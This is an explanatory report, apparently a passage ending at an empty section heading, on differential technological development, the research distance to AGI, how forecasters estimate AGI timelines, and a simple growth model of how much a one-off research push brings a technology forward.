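# Technological distance to AGI and the value of steering research

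## Differential development and technological distance

Differential development is the attempt to change the order in which technologies arrive by advancing protective ones and holding back dangerous ones. The idea comes from the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects, and writers have applied it to nanotechnology, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. In AI, it usually means deciding which lines of research should get more people and money because they seem likely to make advanced systems safer, and which should get less. What that choice can achieve depends partly on the technological distance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is the amount of research still needed to build an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

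### Bostrom's definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined differential technological development as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He emphasised technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology he wanted to increase research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible. In nanotechnology he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack, because a technology that many parties share is extremely hard to contain.

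Bostrom included superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies to hasten. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually in any case, and that developing it first would shorten the interval between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences against it, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little about the risks of superintelligence. Whether or not one accepts his conclusion, the argument illustrates the method, which is to compare two sequences of the same inventions and prefer the one with the shorter dangerous period.

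Bostrom restated the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The new wording refers to the development of dangerous technologies rather than their implementation, and it includes protection against natural risks as well as man-made ones. It is also explicitly relative, so dangerous work need not stop outright as long as protective work gains ground on it. If protection cannot come first, shortening the delay before it arrives still helps, because other countermeasures or luck may get people through a short gap.

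Bostrom admits that the principle makes no sense if the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. So he adds textures that give a clue to the colour, and elastic bands between some balls, so that pulling one drags others along. Anyone who wants to reorder technologies therefore needs some advance idea of their effects and of which ones lead to which. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) set nearly the same conditions for policy. Governments and funders must be able to foresee an innovation's impact and to shift its timing, and the paper judges that both are sometimes possible. Its model case is clean energy, where advancing low-emission technologies early can limit the harm from older ones.

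Bostrom himself states that even a successful reordering has a limit. Buying time does not solve the problem if means of protection are, and remain, far harder to build than means of destruction.

### Why order matters if everything gets built

Bostrom's case for influencing the order in which technologies are developed began with pessimism about bans. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least when it needs no rare materials or large plants and the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. Imperfectly enforced regulation may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal to humanity if it released a self-replicating machine into the natural environment.

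Bostrom later named the general version the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide (*Superintelligence*, 2014, quoted in *Differential technological development*, a 2020 summary on the Effective Altruism Forum). Scientists often conclude from this sort of claim that cutting a field's funding is futile, since somebody else will do the work. Bostrom rejects this conclusion because a technology's arrival date, its builders and the circumstances in which they build it can all still vary. He also notes that researchers almost never raise the futility objection to an increase in their funding, though it applies there just as well. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to do good by funding safety research, because if others would have done the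 same work a little later, the money only made it happen sooner.

The historical record only partly supports pessimism about bans. *Differential Technology Development*, by Anders Sandberg, reviews many attempts. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls and mostly failed, because code spreads easily. But a United Nations protocol outlawed blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them appears to have stayed low. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg thinks the ban has held simply because so few people want cloning. He found no ban completely effective, but bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when demand is weak, or when one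 authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when the work is cheap and easy to hide, the incentives are strong and many parties are involved.

Nielsen (2024) argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because bans, like locks, can be useful even if they don't stop everyone. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, did not end it, but plausibly stopped or long delayed certain kinds of reactor technology by making them too costly to develop. This suggests that a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment. The correction is fair, but it barely weakens the larger idea of differential development. Bostrom's definition already included slowing dangerous technologies, and a delay of several decades changes the order in which technologies arrive.

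The case for differential development would be much weaker if the order of inventions were fixed, as well as the final list. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to fully automate the economy, have argued that physical constraints and economic incentives determine both. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that such total determinism is wrong and that differential development is achievable. The historical evidence partly supports each side. Some sequences are fixed. As Sandberg points out, nobody could build a telescope before somebody could make clear glass. But he also describes inventions that lay idle for a long time until someone put in the effort, and many others that developed slowly and independently of one another, so that their order was largely an accident. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. Had they come before, the pandemics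 that followed European contact with the Americas might not have happened.

The rest of this subject depends only on the fairly modest premise that most feasible and profitable technologies will probably arrive, and that the order of arrival is still open for at least some pairs of them.

### Steering and speed

Changing the order in which technologies arrive is different from changing the overall pace of development. Suppose that at present rates a dangerous capability is ten years away and the safeguard against it is twelve. If the whole field doubles its speed, the capability arrives in five years and the safeguard in six. The danger still comes first, but the gap without a safeguard shrinks from two years to one. If the field halves its speed, they arrive in twenty and twenty-four years, and the gap grows to four. The order reverses if effort is moved to the safeguard so that it arrives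 in nine years while the capability still takes ten.

"Steering" here means moving research effort toward or away from particular subfields. Bostrom's idea of differential technological development is broader, since it also includes slowing a dangerous technology as a whole. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Differential progress*, he originally offered it as an alternative to the view that all technology should slow down. The researcher Paul Christiano makes the matching argument against speeding everything up in a 2014 essay, quoted in the *Differential technological development* summary. He suggests that if the world of 1800 were magically replaced with the world of 1900, the century would be much more pleasant to live through, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner.

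The overall pace of AI still matters, because laws, institutions and habits of cooperation develop at their own pace, and a slower AI field gives them longer to do so. Bostrom similarly argues that if civilisation is gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions, it is better for the riskiest ones to come late. This case for slowing AI relies on changing its pace relative to the rest of society. Unlike the case for steering, it doesn't require a view about which AI subfield is the safe one.

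Much of the work that people hope to advance is not technology in the ordinary sense, so Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", which puts risk-reducing intellectual work ahead of risk-increasing intellectual work. They thought researchers should solve certain problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone built the first superhuman AI. For AI, their proposal means that progress on safety, both philosophical and technical, should outpace progress on capability. Michael Aird, in a 2020 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats Bostrom's original idea as a special case of theirs, and theirs as a special case of a wider "differential progress" that would also include changes such as the spread of democracy, if that turned out to reduce risk. He warns that "progress" in these phrases means lasting change of any kind, good or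 bad. This matters for AI because people trying to steer its development may want slower progress.

### Technological distance

Forecasts about AGI usually take the form of a date. Technological distance is the amount of research that remains, counted in work or discoveries, and it becomes a date only when one adds a rate:

time to AGI = remaining research ÷ average research done per year

If AGI needs 1,000 units of further research, a field doing 200 units a year will get there in five years, and one doing 20 will take fifty. No such unit exists, but the distinction between technological distance and time doesn't depend on one. More researchers, faster hardware or AI systems that do research can all bring the date closer without changing what remains to be discovered.

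Two examples come from *Conversation with an AI Researcher* by Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2017). The anonymous researcher, who worked at a large industry laboratory, saw hardware and data as almost the only constraints on machine learning. This person thought that scientists in the mid-1950s, given the hardware and data of 2017, would have reached roughly the 2017 state of the art in ten to twenty years instead of about sixty. The other example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. People had expected this to take ten years, but it happened within a couple. The researcher thought it came sooner because a company saw promising results and assigned far more engineers and hardware to the problem than anyone had before. These are one person's judgements, and the first is a counterfactual guess, but they show how a predicted date can be badly wrong even when the estimate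 of the remaining work was reasonable.

The gap between the two measures could become much wider. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. If so, AGI, or whatever follows the first such systems, could arrive soon even if a great deal of research must come first.

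Kaufman reasoned about steering in terms of remaining work rather than calendar time. If neglected lines of research look more promising as people enter them, and so catch up without help, an early push accomplishes less when more work remains. A neglected line has about as much opportunity to catch up in a field that does fifty years' worth of research in five years as in one that takes the full fifty. Calendar time also matters if catching up has to wait for something outside research, such as cheaper hardware.

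The word "distance" is often also used for another property, how closely the first AGI will resemble current systems. *Technical Distance to AGI* (2017), an earlier post by Kaufman, uses its title phrase in this sense; this report calls the property technical similarity. Distance and similarity can vary separately. AGI might need decades of further work on memory, reliability and training methods and still be a large neural network that a present-day engineer would recognise. Or it might be a single discovery away, and that discovery might make it as unlike present systems as the transistor was unlike the vacuum tube. A more distant AGI will probably be less similar to some extent, since each further discovery could change the design. But knowing only that AGI is far off is not enough to tell whether work on present systems is wasted.

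### What a push is worth

In this report, a "push" is a one-off addition of research effort that a funder gives a subfield of AI safety, beyond what the subfield would have received anyway. Whether a push is worth making depends on four quantities. This four-part division is the report's own and does not appear in the works discussed above.

- **Size:** how much earlier the subfield reaches its results because of the push, once one subtracts what others would have done anyway.
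- **Persistence:** the share of that lead that remains when AGI arrives.
- **Direction:** the probability that advancing this subfield makes the outcome safer and not more dangerous.
- **Applicability:** how much of the work carries over to the systems that actually arrive.

As a first approximation these multiply. Write *q* for the probability that the direction is right, and suppose that a push in the wrong direction does as much harm as one in the right direction does good. Then:

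expected value ∝ size × persistence × (2*q* − 1) × applicability

Suppose a push brings a safety method forward by two years, half of that lead survives until AGI, the chance *q* of having picked the right direction is three in four, and 40% of the work applies. Since *q* enters the product as 2*q* − 1, the result is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 years, or a little over two months of lasting, useful lead. If *q* is one half, the result is zero, however large the push. If *q* is lower than that, the result is negative, and persistence makes it worse because the mistake lasts.

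The numbers are invented, and the formula treats some quantities as independent when they are not. Technological distance can affect several of them at once, and not always in the same direction. When much research remains, a push has more time to produce results, but the lead it creates also has more time to disappear. If early successes attract more researchers, the lead may grow instead.

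## How forecasters measure the remaining work

Nobody can count the research that still has to happen before AGI, so forecasters measure a proxy and convert it into years. They have asked researchers how far their fields have come, counted past discoveries, estimated how much computation a human-level system would need, and recorded the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Each conversion requires choosing an endpoint and a rate of progress, and those two choices account for much of the disagreement between published dates.

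### The fraction already covered

The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher until 1993, asked in *AI Progress Estimate* how much of the distance to human-level ability AI had covered in the previous twenty years. He first posed the question in 2012. His own guess was 5 to 10% for the probabilistic methods he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others with twenty years in the field roughly agreed, and Hanson inferred that human-level AI was at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries.

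Over the next five years he asked other specialists the same question as he met them. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing and Wendy Hall less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that programs in his area, constraint satisfaction, had passed human ability twenty years earlier.

The simplest way to turn such answers into dates assumes constant speed. If a field covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, then:

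years left = *T* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

At a constant pace, a field that covered 10% of the distance to human-level AI (HLAI) in twenty years needs another 180 years, and one that covered 5% needs another 380. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts did this calculation for the answers Hanson collected and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

The result changes completely if the field is speeding up. Suppose its speed doubles every *D* years, both in the period the researchers looked back on and afterwards:

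years left = *D* × log₂[1 + (1 − 2^(−*T*/*D*)) × (1 − *f*) / *f*]

If speed doubles every ten years, a field that has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years needs about 30 more years, and one that has covered 5% needs about 39. Halving the estimated fraction therefore adds less than a decade to the forecast, compared with two centuries at constant speed.

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed a mismatch between two kinds of estimate. Researchers asked directly for a date put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, yet most subfields had apparently covered only 5 or 10% of the distance in twenty years. Acceleration may explain the mismatch, since the two estimates are consistent if the speed of progress doubles about once a decade. But the researchers who gave the small fractions reported little acceleration.

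Estimates also vary widely with experience in the field. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question about the years they had worked in their subfields. If progress continues at the same speed, their answers imply a median of 36 years from 2020. The figure is 142 years for the eight respondents with at least twenty years' experience and 24 for those with less than ten. AI Impacts suggests that most progress may have been recent, so veterans average it with slower decades. Newer researchers might also overestimate the progress they have seen. Overall, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating.

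But acceleration needs more people and money every year. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours expects growth in investment and research staff to hit bottlenecks around 2030. If AGI has not arrived by then, it expects progress to slow significantly.

Averaging subfields has another problem. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but a system might need only a few subfields, or one that does not exist yet. Progress in language provides a rough check on the constant-speed method. Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% implied another eighty years of work, but twelve years later a different group of researchers gave an AI system full marks for reading and writing. Natural language processing covers more than reading and writing, but the forecast still looks far too long.

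### Scoring models against a definition

Those marks come from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a more systematic attempt to measure the fraction. The paper defines AGI as AI with at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests, and gives each ability 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. GPT-5 gets all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, but only four for visual processing. It gets none for long-term memory storage, because it cannot keep learning from experience after its training ends.

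The models came out about 29 months apart. If scores kept rising at the same rate, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, until early 2029. But both models scored zero on memory storage, so the same method gives no date for that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% would still be severely limited if it scored zero on memory storage, and they recommend reporting the ten scores separately.

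Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to build this concern into the total. An ordinary average lets strength in mathematics make up for missing memory. Fourati uses the generalised mean, where *n* is the number of abilities and *s* the score on each:

AGI*ₚ* = [(1/*n*) × Σ *sᵢᵖ*]^(1/*p*)

Fourati combines a model's ability scores using a generalised mean with exponent *p*. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and at *p* = 0 it is the geometric mean. Lower values of *p* penalise weak abilities more heavily. Averaging the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The penalty makes sense if general intelligence depends on its weakest part, but its size is partly arbitrary. A zero on any ability would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one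 millionth. Using one thousandth instead would double GPT-5's geometric mean.

A fraction also doesn't show how hard the missing parts are. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) therefore asked what kind of research it would take to improve each ability on which GPT-5 lost points. They expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the weaknesses, including those in vision, hearing and speed, and the tendency to make up facts. They thought continual learning would need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, but probably not one as large as the pretrained transformer, the design on which current language models are based. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he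 wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

Listing what is missing lets critics dispute particular items, but someone still has to judge how hard each unsolved problem is. The scores are also out of date. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Discoveries

The Median Group, a small research group, based a forecast on insights, by which it means advances in understanding that improve AI without using more resources. Its researchers compiled a history of discoveries at least as important as the long short-term memory network, a 1997 design that helped neural networks retain information over long sequences. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed this and other forecasts made up to late 2022, they fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945. This assumes that insights keep arriving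 at a constant rate.

The user of the model must also say what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. One option is a Pareto distribution, which leaves a good chance that nearly everything remains to be discovered. Under this distribution, the probability that AGI needs no more than *k* times the insights found so far is:

1 − *k*^(−α)

With an illustrative α of 1/4 and a count starting in 1945, researchers would have found about 1.53 times as many insights by 2060 as by 2020, and the chance that this is enough is about 10%. The chance reaches one half only when this multiple, *k*, is 16, around the year 3145. Epoch AI's figures for the actual model are similar, with a 10% chance by 2060 and a median after 3000.

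The very late median comes mostly from the assumed distribution. No one can tell from a list of 75 years of discoveries whether the full list is twice as long or sixteen times as long. What counts as one discovery is also unclear, since almost any advance combines earlier ones. And the model leaves out computing power, although larger training runs have driven much of the progress in language models. Epoch AI's staff gave the model only 3% of the weight when they rated five forecasting models.

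They gave 28% to Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which use even less information about AI. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, Davidson starts by assuming that forecasters know almost nothing about how AI development works. He treats past research as a series of failed trials. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a trial, the rule gives about a 20% chance of success by 2036. But it also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research, which is far too high. Replacing the 2 with 300 cuts the 2036 figure to about 4%. A trial can also be a researcher-year, which comes closer to measuring technological distance. In a growing field, this raises the near-term chance because each calendar year contains more trials than the last.

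### Computation

Another old method is to estimate how much computation a brain performs, then work out when that much will be affordable. Muehlhauser gave this method very little weight in a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, last updated in 2016, because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the real obstacle. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but engineers still could not build tiny robots that found their own energy and cooperated to build homes.

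Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system. Cotra used several comparisons, or anchors, including the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, the computation it took to evolve the brain, and models with as many parameters as the brain or the genome. She then forecast when a developer could afford each amount, given more efficient algorithms, cheaper hardware and greater willingness to spend. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052.

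The possible distances ranged from about 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. If affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold every year, it would reach the high end 28 years after the low end. Cotra's median therefore depended heavily on how much weight she gave each anchor. Two years later she moved her median to 2040. She had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough, but part of the twelve-year change came from lowering her bar for what counts as transformative.

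Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE model estimate the requirement the way Cotra did, but also include AI systems that help with AI research. Both use effective compute, which is the computation used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. They divide research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Automation speeds up research, which improves software and so raises effective compute, allowing more automation.

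The Full Takeoff Model gave AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updating the model moved its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 at its median settings. By late 2025, some forecasters thought the performance of AI systems was better evidence about the requirement than any comparison with the brain.

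### The length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters preferred a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024.

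A model with a horizon of several hours fails half the tasks of that length, so it can't reliably do several hours of work. METR also reports a stricter 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

To estimate a date, forecasters must also decide how long a horizon AGI requires. Starting from 16 hours, a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away, which would take ten months at the faster rate and nearly two years at the slower one. A horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) is seven doublings away, which would take between 1.7 and 3.7 years. There is no established horizon for AGI, and perhaps there cannot be one, because some jobs don't divide into separate tasks with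 a clear finish.

The best recent models succeed on too many of METR's tasks for the test to measure their time horizons precisely. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. Testers can locate the 50% point well when a model succeeds on many shorter tasks and fails on many longer ones. If the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks available, the 50% point lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and a few results or a different assumption about the curve can change the estimate substantially. A correction METR made in March 2026 had already cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. For the newest systems, the measure is therefore mainly a lower bound, and the lack of higher values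 is not evidence of a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, based the model it released in December 2025 on METR's series. The model first estimates when an AI could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, which requires a guess about the horizon such a system would have. It links progress to effective compute, while a straight extrapolation assumes that progress depends only on time. In the model, a shortage of chips or investment can therefore slow the trend, and AI assistance with research can speed it up. The model also allows for each doubling to be easier than the last. The forecasters reason that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

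With these changes, the median date for fully automated coding came out three to five years later than in the group's April 2025 model. Most of the shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding, and new evidence contributed less. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his own median in mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. The project has continued to revise its inputs, and in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

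### Fast progress on a long road

Rapid improvement in AI doesn't necessarily mean that AGI is near. *AI is Racing Forward*, a late 2024 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. Researchers tend to test AI on problems that have clear answers and need little outside context, which are also the easiest problems to train it on, so a model may pass the bar examination long before it can practise law. The essay lists troubleshooting an underperforming team and writing a tightly plotted novel among the tasks that AI could not yet do.

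The essay also imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. The robot might seem about to win every event, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate. Some obstacles to AGI may be equally hard to see until AI systems reach them. The reasoning models of 2024, for example, needed a new training method as well as greater scale, and the essay expects AGI to require more breakthroughs of this kind.

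A reader of the essay objected that several of its examples are more about access than intelligence. An AI can't troubleshoot a team whose messages it has never seen, but a company could give it the messages. This is a good objection to those examples, but it doesn't affect the general point about untested abilities. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to score, so even a very long horizon on them wouldn't show how well AI would do in jobs that depend on months of accumulated context.

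But the argument doesn't establish how much work remains, so it is compatible with AGI in five years or in fifty. Progress since 2024 hasn't refuted it, but that progress has been large, and anyone who still expects a lot of work to remain needs to name specific obstacles. Continual learning is the clearest candidate in the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Khoja and Hiscott expect a single breakthrough to solve it.

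### Why the dates differ

Forecasts made in 2026 range from this decade to the middle of the century. The earliest and latest in the table below come from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) in April and May and published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June. The table also includes Khoja's forecast and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in October 2023.

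| Forecaster | Endpoint | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025 | AGI score above 95% (Khoja's estimate) | End of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
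| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The institute's experts and superforecasters differ by only three years when given the same definition. Changing the definition moves the date by four years on Metaculus and by 69 years in the AI Impacts survey. The 69-year gap can't all be remaining research, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The surveyed researchers seem to have reacted to the wording, perhaps because "occupation" made them think of whole jobs and the people who hold them.

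Khoja's date and the expert median of 2050 are more than twenty years apart, but they describe different achievements. A well-educated adult can do well on tests of memory and reasoning without being an excellent surgeon's adviser, tax lawyer and physicist. The institute's dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that is 80%. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median without that condition would be later than 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to treat 2050 with caution even under the demanding definition.

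Definitions explain less of the disagreement between individuals. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the middle half of experts put the chance of automation by 2103 between 25% and 100%. The analysis recommends summarising such a survey with at least two points on the distribution rather than a single median year. One person's forecasts can also change meaning over time. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists a median of 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, at several dates between late 2022 and early 2025. The November 2023 median was for the ability to automate 99% of fully remote jobs, while the February 2024 median was for AGI.

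People disagree even on whether AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that it had, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also criticises Huang for never defining the term. It criticises Marcus, who had helped write the definition based on ten abilities, for turning instead to requirements from a bet, several of which look closer to superintelligence.

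*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares claims about AGI under rival definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires human-level ability across the whole profile, so the systems they tested in 2025 don't count as AGI. According to the paper, this definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it. Google DeepMind researchers use a different scale, which Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*. They call a system "competent AGI" when it matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks and "expert AGI" when it reaches the 90th percentile. Their 2025 update placed existing systems below both levels.

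The right endpoint depends on the decision a forecast is meant to inform. Muehlhauser suggested that someone interested in the job market might ask when machines can replace median workers in 70% of occupations at the same cost as humans. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask only about skills such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ignore the cost. Hendrycks and colleagues list several capabilities that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure or do all AI research without people. A safety method meant to guard against one of these has to be ready before that capability arrives, which may be much sooner than the forecast date for AGI.

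## How much a push changes when a technology arrives

The same piece of research can bring a technology forward by months or by days, depending on how much work remains and how fast the field is growing. In *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*, a 2015 post for the Open Philanthropy Project, Nick Beckstead suggested that a series of important papers might speed up advanced AI by much more time if it was about 20 years away than if it was more than 100 years away. He didn't explain why. The claim is a little surprising, because the papers contribute the same amount of work in both cases and would save the same amount of time if the field always worked at the same speed.

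### A growing field

The following model is this report's own illustration. Let *W* be the work that remains before a technology arrives, *r*₀ the field's present yearly output and *g* the rate at which output grows. Growth here depends only on the passage of time, as it would if more people and money came in each year regardless of what the research found. After *t* years the field's yearly output is:

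*r*(*t*) = *r*₀ × e^(*gt*)

Adding up this output from now until year *T* gives the total work done by then:

(*r*₀ / *g*) × (e^(*gT*) − 1)

The technology arrives when this total equals *W*. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

*r*₀ × e^(*gT*) = *r*₀ + *gW*

The left side is the field's yearly output at the moment of arrival. A push that does Δ*W* units of work spares the field its last Δ*W* units, which it would have done at that final speed. So the time saved is the work saved divided by the final speed:

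Δ*T* = Δ*W* / (*r*₀ + *gW*)

This is an approximation, since the field's speed changes slightly during the time saved, but it is close for small pushes.

Suppose *r*₀ is 1, *g* is 0.1 and the push is 1 unit, or one year's work at the present rate. If 10 units remain, the technology arrives in about seven years, when the field is doing 2 units a year, and the push brings that forward by half a year. If 100 units remain, it arrives in about 24 years, when the field is doing 11 units a year, and the push brings that forward by about 33 days. Without growth, the technology would arrive in 10 years in the first case and 100 in the second, and the push would bring either date forward by a full year.

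The formula can also use the time to arrival instead of the remaining work:

Δ*T* = (Δ*W* / *r*₀) × e^(−*gT*)

At 3% growth, a push worth one year of present output brings AI forward by about 200 days if AI is 20 years away and 18 days if it is 100 years away. At 10% growth, the figures are 49 days and 24 minutes. The 24-minute figure is absurd because it requires the field to grow to 22,000 times its present size. But even modest growth is enough to make Beckstead's remark right.

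However, a push doesn't always gain more time when the technology arrives early. If the field with 100 units remaining became ten times as productive today, the technology would arrive in seven years instead of 24, but the same 1-unit push would gain only 18 days instead of 33, because it would be smaller relative to the field's output. How much time a push gains under a forecast of early AGI therefore depends on whether the forecast assumes little remaining work or a lot of research per year.

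A push also doesn't gain more time simply because the funder waits until AGI is closer. As the field advances, *W* falls and yearly output rises, and in this model the sum *r*₀ + *gW* stays the same. A paper this year therefore saves as many days as an equally useful paper five years from now, as long as both appear before AGI and nobody else would have written them. A funder who learns that less work remains than they thought has reason to expect more from a push, but not one who merely sees the field complete some of that work.

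A permanent increase in effort saves more time when more work remains, because the field makes the extra effort for longer. If the field in the first example permanently raises its output by 5%, the technology arrives about three months earlier when 10 units remain and about five months earlier when 100 remain. In the second case the field does about ten times as much extra work, but each extra unit still saves only about a fifth as much time.

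### How fast AI research is growing

According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. That corresponds to a *g* of about 0.23, or a doubling every three years. This overstates the growth somewhat, because one of the five held no conference in 2014. If the average paper now contributes less than it did, useful output has also grown more slowly than the number of papers. Other inputs have grown much faster. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

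If research output keeps growing at a rate of 0.23 per year, a push worth one year of present output gains nearly four months when AGI is five years away and less than four days when it is twenty years away.

Paul Christiano roughly estimated the effect of a real push in the discussion below his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. A critic argued that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, depending among other things on how fast investment was growing and how quickly its returns diminished.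 He guessed less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

The growth model gives a similar answer for the single year. With AGI five years away and *g* at 0.23, an extra 2 to 5% of one year's output brings AGI two to six days closer. Both answers are estimates based on the same share of investment, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The critic also thought that each dollar ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar invested in AI, because more of the money would go directly to building AGI. That would turn a few days into a few weeks. The critic also worried that ChatGPT might have started a race between companies, which the formula can't capture because a race would change the growth rate.

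### Large and small fields

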